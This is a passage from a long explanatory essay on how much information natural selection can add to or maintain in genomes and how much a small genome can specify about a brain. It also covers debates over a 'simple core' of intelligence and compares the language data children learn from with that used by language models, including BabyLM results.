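The answer depends on whether the steps must happen in order. If each is useful on its own, all ten can spread during the same 130 generations, and recombination can bring them together in one genome. A hundred unrelated improvements elsewhere in the body could spread at the same time. If each step is useless until the previous one is in place, Worden's total holds for that organ, although other organs could still be improving.

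*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes how much interactions between sites can limit the improvements selection makes to a genome. In the standard model of these interactions, a population starts with a random genome and adopts one beneficial mutation after another until no single change would help. Without interactions, it reaches the best possible genome after changing about 75 percent of the sites. If every site interacts with every other, it gets stuck after about ln(3L − 1) improvements, where L is the number of sites. For a bacterium with five million sites, that is about 17.

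Selection then protects all five million sites, because any change would do harm, but it has altered only one in 300,000 of them. Counting protected sites would attribute ten million bits to selection, even though nearly the entire sequence is random. This is an extreme version of the gap Aaronson described between what a program contains and what its author chose, and another reason to treat the 63 megabytes of the functional genome as an upper limit.

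Real genomes lie somewhere between these extremes. Interactions are common, but studies comparing the DNA of many people also find that a typical trait depends on a large number of variants with small effects. MacKay's assumption therefore seems reasonable for adjusting existing traits, such as the size of an organ, but poor for assembling a new organ from parts that are useless on their own.

Even the benefit of recombination depends on the model. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) describes populations in which luck partly determines who survives. In this model, asexual populations always evolve faster than sexual ones, and sexual populations hardly progress once luck plays too large a part.

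### A bound that includes population size

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that does not assume additive fitness. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely outcome of evolution from what mutation and chance alone would produce. Suppose a population evolved many times from the same start. A site would carry two bits if selection always led to the same base pair there, and none if the outcome varied as much as it would without selection.

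Their bound on the information that a population gains per generation is

ΔD ≤ kNC

where N is the population size, k is 2 in a sexual species and 1 in an asexual one, and C measures the variation in fitness. C is zero if everyone has the same expected number of offspring, and one bit if the fitter half does all the breeding. When selection is weak, C is about 0.72 times the variance in relative fitness. An earlier paper, *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012), had already equated this variance with the information that a population acquires about its environment.

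The factor kN appears because producing N children with two parents each requires 2N choices of a parent, and selection can influence every one. These choices can contribute different information if selection is weak and acts on many sites, but they mostly contribute the same information if selection is very strong. In the extreme case, only the carriers of one new variant breed, so the variant takes over in a single generation and every choice contributes the same information. The population gains only one bit per unit of C, instead of up to N. Hledík and colleagues explain Kimura's and Worden's stricter limits this way, since Kimura and Worden both used models that leave out chance.

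For humans, Hledík and colleagues assume a population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, which allows 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, selection could have added 600 million bits, or 75 megabytes, about a tenth of the genome's capacity. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. Interactions between genes can also keep a population far below the bound, though the bound still holds.

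### Adding information and maintaining it

Yudkowsky's 2007 argument that a species can maintain at most 25 megabytes of information began with the principle of "one mutation, one death". If a harmful mutation raises its carrier's risk of death by 0.01 percent, it will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it kills one. A more harmful mutation kills sooner and spreads less. Either way, each new mutation eventually causes about one death, so a minor gene takes as much selection to maintain as a vital one.

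Mammals make about one copying error per 100 million bases in each generation. Yudkowsky assumed that one bit of selection could remove about one error per generation, so selection could protect no more than 100 million bases. At two bits per base, that is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument. Each pair of parents had four children with randomly shuffled genes, and the fitter half of the population survived. The result did not match the argument, and when Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program, he found that the amount of information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation but still thought that species gain about one bit per generation, because nobody sees them gaining thousands.

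A later summary on LessWrong attributes the failure to an unstated assumption that each death removes only one mutation. One death can remove many, because the individuals that die tend to carry more harmful mutations than average. If individuals carry M harmful mutations on average, the number varies by about √M by chance, so removing the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by roughly √M. Suppose that L sites in the genome matter and each mutates with probability u per generation. Mutation then adds uL harmful mutations per individual each generation, and selection can remove at most about √L. The two balance when L is about 1/u². If u is one in 100 million, L is 10¹⁶ sites, or about three million times the length of the human genome.

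Watkins derived the same inverse-square law mathematically. For asexual species he found a much lower limit, proportional to the logarithm of the population size divided by u. With a mutation rate of one in a thousand, a very long genome in a sexual species can carry about 115,000 bits, while a short genome that selection keeps free of errors can carry about 700.

The higher figure can be reached only if the information is spread across many sites, each only slightly more likely than chance to hold the favoured value. Watkins compares this arrangement to an error-correcting code, which stores a message so that it survives damage to some of its parts. Aaronson had raised the possibility of such codes in his discussion with Yudkowsky but thought evolution was unlikely to have found one. In Watkins's model, the code arises on its own because selection acts on the combined effect of many sites.

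Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with a genome of 1,000 sites. Each site carried only about 0.09 bits, but together they carried 88 bits, and maintaining this information took very little variation in fitness. Without recombination, a population maintained less information for the same variation in fitness.

This doesn't show that humans could maintain 10¹⁶ sites, because Watkins's ceiling requires a population of at least 1/(4u), or 25 million at the human mutation rate, and the human population was far smaller for most of its history. Hledík and colleagues say that how much real species can maintain is an open problem. Shadrin and Parkhomchuk argue in *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity* (2014) that genomes are close to their maximum. Related species have roughly the same number of functional mutations per genome per generation, even when their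 genomes differ greatly in size, and a common upper limit would explain this. Yudkowsky's calculation fails to establish his particular number, but a limit may still exist.

We could also infer little about the speed of evolution from such a limit, because even a species far below its maximum could stay the same for millions of years if no better variant arose.

### The human line since the split from chimpanzees

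The human and chimpanzee lines split about 250,000 generations ago. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 250,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes, to the human line since then. In MacKay's model, 100 million sites reach their best values in roughly 10,000 to 20,000 generations, less than a tenth of the time since the split.

| Calculation | Bits per generation | Information gained in 250,000 generations |
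|---|---|---|
| Kimura's estimate | 0.29 | 9 kB |
| One-bit limit | 1 | 31 kB |
| MacKay's model with 100 million sites | about 5,000 until every site is set | 12.5 MB |
| Human example of Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 19 MB |

The highest total is about 2,000 times the lowest, and none of these figures is an estimate of what happened. The two larger ones rely on MacKay's model, which starts with variation at every site, but living people have the same base pair at nearly every site, so many improvements must wait for a mutation. The model also assumes that everyone who dies is in the less fit half of the population. The smaller figures leave out the main advantage of sexual reproduction.

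DNA comparisons can't settle the matter yet, because nobody knows how much selection contributed to the inherited difference between the two species' minds. The upper estimate of that difference, a few megabytes, is about a hundred times what the one-bit limit allows, but chance may account for most of the difference.

The slow reading's premise that natural selection builds slowly has to rest on the historical record, not on a mathematical limit. Human abilities took a very long time to evolve, but this may have been because suitable mutations were lacking, because genes had to change in a particular order, or because greater intelligence brought no advantage for long periods. Each of these causes would have different implications for someone trying to build the same abilities on purpose.

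If selection can add hundreds of bits per generation, the fast reading also loses a possible support. One could no longer argue, with Worden, that the step from an ape's abilities to a person's must be simple because humans have had too little time to evolve much new brain design. The direct count of DNA differences still suggests a small step, but a few megabytes leave room for far more new design than 31 kilobytes would. Comparisons with reinforcement learning that assume evolution adds one bit per generation have the same weakness.

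## What a small genome can specify about a brain

A complete list of the connections in a human brain would be far too long to fit in the genome. Zador starts from about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes 100 trillion connections. Recording where one connection leads means identifying one neuron among 100 billion, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. All the connections together need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome and more than seven million times that of the functional genome.

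Changing the assumptions makes little difference. If each neuron could connect only to its nearest 10,000 neighbours, one connection would take about 13 bits instead of 37, and the list would still be over 200,000 times too long for the genome to hold. Zador also leaves out connection strengths, which would add a few bits per connection.

A genome can hold a list of every connection in a brain if the brain is small enough. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A table with one bit for every possible pair of neurons would take 302² bits, or about 91,000. The worm's genome of 100 million base pairs can hold 200 million bits, enough for about 2,000 such tables. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, but a human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons.

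Zador's figure applies to wiring with no pattern. Regular wiring takes less information to describe, and the genome doesn't have to specify connections that experience will set later.

### Short rules for large networks

A rule that connects every neuron to its four nearest neighbours produces a grid, and the rule is equally short for a hundred neurons or a hundred billion. If the neurons come in two colours and connect only to neighbours of the opposite colour, the same kind of rule gives a more complex network.

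Nerve fibres find their targets partly by detecting molecules on the surfaces of other cells. The genome can give each type of cell a set of these markers and specify which ones attract each other. With 37 markers, each present or absent, there are enough combinations to give every neuron in the human brain its own label. The genome could hold rules about the markers, such as "cells with marker A connect to cells with marker B", though it couldn't list the partners of every label.

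Reusing the same instructions saves more space in the genome. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, seems to consist largely of copies of one basic circuit, and the parts that handle vision and hearing have quite similar wiring. Some of the brain's structure can also form through use. In models of the visual cortex, simple rules that adjust connections according to activity can produce groups of cells that respond to edges at the same angle.

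Rules like these can build a retina, but they don't explain why a spider knows how to make a web or why a rat that has never met a fox fears its smell. Such abilities seem to require specific wiring. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short description can specify that wiring.

### A small network that wires a larger one

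The researchers used a small artificial network in place of the genome and a larger one in place of the brain. Each neuron in the large network has a label, typically ten binary digits long. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair wires the whole large network. Training alternates between the two:

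1. The large network starts with random connections and practises its task for a while.
2. The small network learns to reproduce the resulting connections as well as it can.
3. Its imperfect copy becomes the large network's new starting point, and the cycle repeats, 500 times in the main experiments.

The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. A small network with 1,973 parameters generated a large one with 636,010, or 322 times as many. The large network recognised 94 percent of new digits before any training of its own, compared with 10 percent for a network with random connections and 98 percent for one trained in the ordinary way. When the small network had only 613 parameters, 1,038 times fewer than the large one, accuracy was 79 percent. Shuffling the generated connections reduced accuracy to 10 percent, so the result depended on their pattern and not just on their typical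 strength.

The redundancy in trained networks makes these numbers less surprising. Engineers can often delete 90 percent of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy. The labels also helped. Each input neuron's label contained the coordinates of its pixel, so the small network didn't have to learn which pixels were next to each other.

Zador had suggested that a bottleneck might be an advantage. Rules that must fit into a small space cannot record every detail of one situation, so they should carry over better to new ones. In the first test of this idea, Shuvaev and colleagues used the digit network as a starting point for recognising clothing, but it learned somewhat more slowly than a network with random connections. They suspected that digits were too easy to recognise and that the network had learned nothing general about images.

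The results were better on harder tasks. The researchers trained a nine-layer network on colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats. After 92-fold compression, the network recognised 76 percent of new photographs without further training, compared with 89 percent for the fully trained network. They then retrained both versions on photographs of house numbers. Starting from either version cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. When they transferred only the first layer, the compressed version learned faster, reaching 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning, probably because those layers had specialised in the original objects.

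Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah learned to move. The cheetah earned rewards for running fast, and without compression it often learned to tumble or glide on its back. With compression, it ran normally. When the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger, the compressed networks did badly at first but adapted within several hundred attempts, much sooner than uncompressed ones, which first had to unlearn their odd movements. These networks were compressed only 4.9-fold. On the video game *BeamRider*, a network still played almost as well as the original after 3,500-fold compression, but the researchers didn't test whether this helped it learn other games.

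These experiments show that a short description can give a network specific abilities before it has any experience, but not that a genome could do the same for a human brain, which would need a far higher compression ratio. Larger networks may compress further, because the smallest possible description in this method grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but nobody has tested the method at close to the scale of a brain.

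The experiments also show little about how long evolution would take to find such a description. Both networks learned by gradient descent, and what the large network learned in one round went straight into the small one. Animals can't transfer what they learn into their DNA this way. Shuvaev and colleagues accept that this transfer is unrealistic but think that natural selection can have a similar effect. If animals that learn some behaviour quickly survive more often, selection will favour genes that leave less and less of it to learn.

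Later work has applied the method to other kinds of network. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a version in which the small network sets a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a single value, which is closer to the randomness of real development. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a small network to wire a memory system. In one task, a network reads a stream of ones and zeros and must report whether the last *n* digits contain an odd or even number of ones. Each time *n* increases, the network gains another copy of the same module, and the small network generates the connections between modules.

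With direct training, the number of parameters to learn grew in proportion to the number of modules and to the square of their size, but with the small network it hardly grew as modules were added. The generated connections also withstood random changes better when the modules were small. But the task repeats the same operation at every step, so it suits repetitive wiring. Some small networks also took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting values, while direct training was more reliable.

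### Wiring rules, learning algorithms or reward functions

Zador thinks the genome's wiring rules produce much of an animal's behaviour and provide a scaffold for learning. For example, human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them when they first see them. An infant still has to learn which face belongs to whom.

Alternatively, the genome may mostly specify a general learning algorithm and its settings, such as the number of layers in the network. This would take very little space, since code for an eight-layer network is hardly longer than code for a six-layer one. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) explored this possibility in artificial networks by evolving a compact set of rules for how connections change with experience.

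Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, favours a third possibility. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), another of Patel's interviews, he suggested that much of the knowledge evolution built into the brain is in its reward functions, the rules that determine which outcomes a learner seeks or avoids. AI developers usually choose mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that the brain instead has many specialised goals, which apply to different regions and switch on at different stages of development, like a curriculum.

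It is hard to see how a genome could specify such goals when so much of what people care about is new. A podcast guest may feel ashamed to think that a famous scientist will hear their mistake, but podcasts did not exist when shame evolved. Marblestone takes his answer from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a steering part and a learning part. The steering part contains innate reactions and includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part includes the cortex.

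1. The steering part has crude senses of its own. When something small and dark skitters towards the body, it triggers a flinch, which also serves as a penalty.
2. Cells in the learning part, perhaps in the amygdala, learn to predict the flinch shortly before it happens.
3. These cells receive signals from everything the cortex has learned about the world. They come to respond to the word "spider", or to someone saying that there is a spider on your back.

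The genome needs to supply only the crude detector, the flinch and a way to train the predictor. Experience extends the fear to situations that never arose during evolution.

Patel pointed out that this would explain how so little DNA can do so much, because a reward function can be a single line of code. A thousand such lines, at 50 characters each, would take up 50 kilobytes. The true figure is probably higher, because a short line of code can depend on a long program elsewhere. For example, a rule about skittering insects needs a way to detect them, which the genome also has to build. When Patel raised a similar difficulty, Marblestone replied that it was a reason to expect the steering part to take up much of the genome's instructions for the brain.

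Marblestone's main evidence comes from atlases of cell types, especially in the mouse brain. Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and other researchers distinguish the types by sequencing the RNA in single cells to see which genes each cell is using. He says the steering regions contain far more varied and specialised cell types than the cortex, perhaps thousands, as his theory predicts. A circuit that must work without learning needs special cell types that recognise the right partners by their surface molecules. A learning network can make do with a few types because experience adjusts its connections.

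The atlases are better evidence of where innate wiring is than of what it does. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which would need specialised circuits even if the brain had very few reward functions. Marblestone acknowledged that nobody knows how all these cells are connected or exactly what they do, and he had no estimate of how much DNA specifies them.

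All three proposals may be partly right, since reward functions need wiring and a learning algorithm needs something to learn from. If human abilities depend mainly on one general algorithm, a single discovery might supply most of what machines lack. If they depend on many specialised rewards, AI developers may have to work out many of them, although a machine could do without some, such as those for taste.

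### From a small genome to a simple algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that human intelligence has an undiscovered "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. He thinks the cortex runs a largely uniform learning algorithm across about 100 million repeating units, starting from random connections. He says that even someone who disagrees about the cortex must accept that the whole brain's algorithm fits into a small genome. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, which natural selection had not prepared them for.

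Byrnes expects a sudden change once someone finds the core, based on this and on his views about what the brain computes. He thinks training a human-level system would take about a thousandth of the computation used for the largest language model of 2022, hence his guess about a single graphics card. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, might take no more than 30 person-years of research. He guesses, with little confidence, that finding the core will take 5 to 25 years.

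The size of the genome is evidence only that the algorithm is short, and whether it counts as short depends on what it is compared with. At 40 characters a line, 63 megabytes would hold about 1.6 million lines of code, which is tiny next to a wiring diagram of the brain but large for a program. The part that specifies the brain is probably much smaller than 63 megabytes, but the limit doesn't by itself rule out a complicated design. A LessWrong commenter on *Foom and doom 1* added that other machinery in the body may construct parts of the algorithm, so the DNA may not contain all of it.

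A short program can also be very hard to find if partly correct attempts give no sign of being close. No search could try every program of even 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, because there are about 10⁹⁰ of them, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. One reply to Byrnes used language models as an example. A guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of how they work, yet researchers needed many years to develop them.

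Byrnes accepts this point and uses it to explain why nobody has found the core already. He compared the search to proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He wrote that the proof might be elegant and still be extremely hard to discover. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it together with Anthropic's model Claude. The computer-checkable version of the proof is 17 million lines long, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). That makes it a poor example of a simple answer for now, although Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly, according to his letter reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

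Byrnes expected language models to help find the new algorithm only as ordinary research tools, like search engines. That expectation now looks too low, because Claude contributed central ideas to the proof. The proof also shows that a problem can go unsolved for more than 150 years and then be solved once a new kind of searcher works on it. The decades that neuroscientists have spent on the cortex are therefore weak evidence that finding its algorithm will take decades more.

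Several replies question whether the change would be sudden. One argues that natural selection builds complex things in small steps, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many innovations that were each useful when they arose. The commenter imagined about twenty of them, which would easily fit in the genome. Researchers who found them one at a time would make gradual progress. Another commenter objected that engineers also developed the steam engine in steps, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may not get it to run until the last part is in place.

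Byrnes replied that a system with missing parts could do only what language models can already do, so it would look unimpressive until it was almost complete. That depends on whether developers can make up for the missing parts. The commenter who gave the 30-page example thinks they can, by combining an early version with a language model or running it on far more computers. If so, a system that automates much of AI research would appear on a large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card.

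Byrnes also compares the new algorithm to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed little more effort to surpass all humans than to reach the level of a skilled player. The same commenter estimated that this step still requires 30 to 300 times as much computation, and noted that programs for chess and Go took many years to pass through the range of human ability.

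People also disagree about which part of the brain AI has yet to match. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thought that the cortex and language models do roughly the same kind of thing. On this view, AI lacks a counterpart to the regions below the cortex, and developers could add one to a language model. This is close to Marblestone's emphasis on reward functions, and it would allow a more gradual transition than Byrnes expects.

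The genome's small size is not evidence that such an algorithm would take little computation to run. Zador gives the example of a one-sentence rule: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. Carrying out that rule takes an enormous amount of computation. Likewise, the rule for wiring a grid stays the same length as the grid grows, but running the larger network takes more computation.

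## How much data a child learns from

By about age 13, a child has heard roughly 100 million words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares this with the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3, a language model from 2024. A token is a word or a piece of one, so the model received on the order of 100,000 times as much language as the child. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that people hear and read 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is about 50,000 to a million times as much.

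These ratios compare how much data each learner received, but sample efficiency is about how much a learner needs. Llama 3 can write in several languages and answer questions about law and chemistry, and some of its extra text went into abilities that no 13-year-old has. Children also learn from much besides words.

### What the senses deliver

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the human senses gather about a billion bits per second, mostly through the eyes. A cone, one of the cells that detect light in the retina, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in each eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve has only about a million fibres. Each can fire about 50 times a second and carry two bits each time, so the nerve's capacity is at most 100 million bits per second. Recordings from guinea pigs suggest that in natural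 conditions the human nerve carries only about 10 million.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun used figures of this kind in 2024 to argue that a four-year-old has taken in over 50 times as much data as the largest language models. The result depends on where one measures the flow of data. The table covers the first 12 years of life, or about 200 million waking seconds. The last column compares each total with Llama 3's training text, which would compress to roughly 7.5 terabytes (TB) at one bit per letter.

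| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Compared with Llama 3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the senses | 1 billion | 25,000 TB | 3,300 times as much |
| One optic nerve, maximum | 100 million | 2,500 TB | 330 times as much |
| One optic nerve, natural conditions | 10 million | 250 TB | 33 times as much |
| Behaviour | 10 | 250 MB | 1/30,000 as much |

The figure for behaviour comes from tasks with a clear right answer. An expert typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about ten bits per second. The record for memorising a shuffled deck of cards, 12.74 seconds, is equivalent to 18 bits per second. The record for memorising ones and zeros over five minutes is equivalent to 5 bits per second. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45 bits per second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*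 (2026) explains, the measure includes only what changes the outcome of the task, so pressing a key harder adds nothing because it produces the same letter.

A child probably learns at a rate between these extremes, but nobody knows where. Someone who stares at a wall for a minute receives 60 billion bits through the senses, nearly all of them repetition or noise. A learner can learn only from what it could not have predicted, which depends on what it already knows.

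Zheng and Meister think the brain learns very little from this stream, even unconsciously. They cite experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges with orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. Learning the new range perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits. Other general properties of scenes also take few bits to learn, because they are much alike in every part of the visual field and the brain needs to learn them only once.

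This argument works for edges and colours, but a child also learns what dogs, cups and particular faces look like from many angles, and that must take far more than a few bits. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that sights people never consciously notice might shape the brain at a higher rate, though they know of no convincing explanation of how. Their figure of ten bits per second is a good measure of how much information people can act on, but it is less certain that it limits how much they can learn.

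### Blind and deafblind people

People born blind are just as intelligent as sighted people and learn language from similar amounts of speech, even though Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99 percent of the data reaching a sighted person's brain. This suggests that the quantity of sensory data does not explain why children need so few words to learn language. Patel likewise concludes that billions of extra sensory tokens do not explain why people are smart.

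Blindness is good evidence against LeCun's comparison of totals, but weaker evidence that experience beyond words doesn't matter, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around, and talks with people who respond. A language model trained only on text does none of this, so comparing it with a blind child leaves open whether a small amount of the right experience makes words easier to learn. Byrnes points out that counting a child's vision would also require counting the many images the newest models train on.

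Deafblind people would make a stronger case, because they lack both of the senses that supply most of the data. But the best-known example, the American writer Helen Keller, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Deafblindness from birth is rare and often comes with other medical conditions, which makes it hard to tell the effect of the missing input alone.

Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is doubtful for those who grow up in signing families, since sign languages are complete languages and a child can see one used all day. Although children can evidently do without most sensory data, deaf children who have no such access to language in their early years often have lasting difficulties with it.

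### How much people retain

Zheng and Meister multiply about 100 trillion synapses by five bits each to get an upper limit of roughly 50 terabytes for human memory. But a synapse need not store anything useful, and *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* recommends the approach of the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who measured what people could remember. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) used several methods, including rates of learning and forgetting, to estimate that people remember about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

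One of Landauer's methods used tests in which people look at many pictures and later pick them out from new ones. It assumes that the brain gives each picture a random code. If the codes were short, new pictures would often match an old code by accident, and people would wrongly recognise them. From people's accuracy, Landauer estimated that the codes must be 10 to 14 bits per item. A much larger experiment later gave 13.8 bits. Other researchers criticised Landauer's work in detail, and his methods measure little of what people learn in skills such as riding a bicycle, so the total is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

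Language accounts for a small part of it. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) asked how many bits it would take to pick out what an English speaker knows from everything the speaker might have had to learn instead:

| Kind of knowledge | Best guess (bits) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 50 sounds at 15 bits |
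| Forms of words | 400,000 | 40,000 words at 10 bits |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 40,000 words at 300 bits |
| Frequencies of words | 80,000 | How well people judge which words are common |
| Grammar | 697 | Choosing among possible sentence structures |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, with a range from 0.1 to 5 megabytes. Nearly all of it comes from the estimate for word meanings. Mollica and Piantadosi treat meanings as regions in a 300-dimensional space, and find that locating a word among its neighbours takes about one bit per dimension. The essay *How much information is in a language?* calls the paper's assumptions unconvincing and notes that everything except meaning fits into less than 62 kilobytes. The method also measures only the information needed to tell one meaning from another, such as an accordion from a harmonium, which is much less than the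 information needed to play either instrument.

The lower limit assumes that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to match each one to its word. Choosing the right matching would still take log₂(40,000!), or about 554,000 bits.

These estimates are of the same general size as the genome:

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of a language (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.5 MB |
| Functional genome, at two bits per base pair | 63 MB |
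| 100 million words, compressed to one bit per letter | 63 MB |
| Lifetime memory (Landauer) | 125 MB |
| Ten bits per second during every waking hour to age 20 | about 500 MB |
| One complete copy of the genome | 775 MB |
| Ten bits per second for 100 years without sleep (Zheng and Meister) | just under 4 GB |

Landauer's figure is twice the size of the functional genome, much of which has nothing to do with the brain. This supports the fast reading's premise that people learn most of what they know, but by a far smaller margin than comparing the genome with the brain's wiring would suggest. Size is also a poor measure of importance, because a few bits that set how the brain learns can affect everything a person ever remembers.

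A child hears 100 million words, which contain about 40 times as much information as Mollica and Piantadosi think a speaker retains. A lack of information in the words is therefore probably not why language models need so many more.

### Language models on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how well models learn from about as much language as a child gets. Entrants may train on up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. For the 2026 contest, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new category that adds Dutch and Chinese to English. Models may train on the same text repeatedly, but the main category limits total training to a billion words, or ten passes through 100 million words (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026).

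The usual test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the contest and related work. The best model in the review, GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after training on 100 million. Individual people score just under 90 percent, and a majority vote among 20 people scores 96 percent.

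People and machines score almost the same on this test when both learn from the same number of words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some small models even match a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Large models must be using most of their trillions of extra words to learn something other than basic grammar.

However, GPT-BERT had help from its training text and from repetition. Bazin and colleagues report that the text was one-third contest material, one-third educational web pages and one-third Cosmopedia, a collection of texts written by a much larger language model. Only about 10 percent was speech addressed to children. Training also repeated the text many times, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of earlier contests defended unlimited repetition by arguing that people can return to things they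 remember, but Bazin and colleagues find no evidence for this comparison.

Rarer constructions are much harder for the small models. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, a speaker must move the second "is" to the front, not the first. Children learn to use the structure of the sentence to do this, and several studies suggest that they process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues found that small models scored barely above chance on such questions, and that going from 10 million to 50 million words of training text didn't help. The kind of text made no consistent difference either. In one comparison, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia.

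Knowledge of the world is weaker still. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models for the 2026 contest that learn how to divide words into pieces. This method raised one standard design's score on BLiMP from 74.7 to 78.2 percent. The best of the models scored only 55.4 percent on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing scores 50, and 22.3 percent on a test of tracking which objects are in which box, where guessing scores 20.

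Charpentier and colleagues also found that the small models could not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in their input. Earlier research suggests that models develop the mechanism for this only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the contest's limit on distinct words. This ability accounts for much of how quickly large models handle unfamiliar material, so a model trained on only as many words as a child receives lacks both facts and a better way of learning.

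Progress has been uneven. Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from the first contest that models could learn robust rules of language from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. In the 2025 contest, the winner in the 100-million-word category averaged 58.4 on language tasks, below the 63.0 of a GPT-BERT model that the organisers trained for comparison. Presenting easy sentences before hard ones was again the most popular approach, but changes to the network's design or training goal worked better.

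### Learning words from a child's own view

Other researchers train a network on some of what a particular child saw and heard. Their main source is SAYCam, a collection of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In the best-known study, Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on about 60 hours of video from one child, less than 1 percent of the child's waking time over that period.

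The network receives single frames together with the words spoken at the time. Training makes its internal descriptions of a frame and an utterance more alike if they occurred together and less alike if they did not. People say "ball" in many different scenes, but more of those scenes contain a ball than chance would predict, so the network gradually associates the word with the object. It chose the right picture for a word from four options about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

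Later work has removed some of the study's limitations. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data and extended the method to all three children. Another limitation was that the original network had gone through its video hundreds of times in random order. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a system called BabyCL on the same kind of video in a single pass, in the order it was recorded. BabyCL keeps a limited store of past examples to replay, and it came much closer than earlier single-pass methods to the results of unrestricted training.

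*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) used a newer collection of video from about 50 children and found that performance improved strongly with more paired frames and utterances. However, some of its networks began with vision systems already trained on huge numbers of internet images. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) kept 138 of SAYCam's 478 hours as pairs of clips and speech, partly by using another trained model to discard speech that didn't match the picture. A child has to work out without such help which remarks refer to something in view.

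These experiments show that a simple learner can connect some words to objects using very little of a child's experience, but choosing among four pictures is far easier than using a word in conversation. Adding pictures also hasn't made language models learn more from the same number of words. The only entry in the picture-and-text category of the 2025 BabyLM contest scored 26.7 on visual tasks, while the organisers' own model scored 49.7. On language tasks, the organisers' best picture-and-text model averaged 55.8, while their best text-only model averaged 63.0, although many of the words in the picture-and-text model's training data came from image captions.

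### A video game without familiar cues

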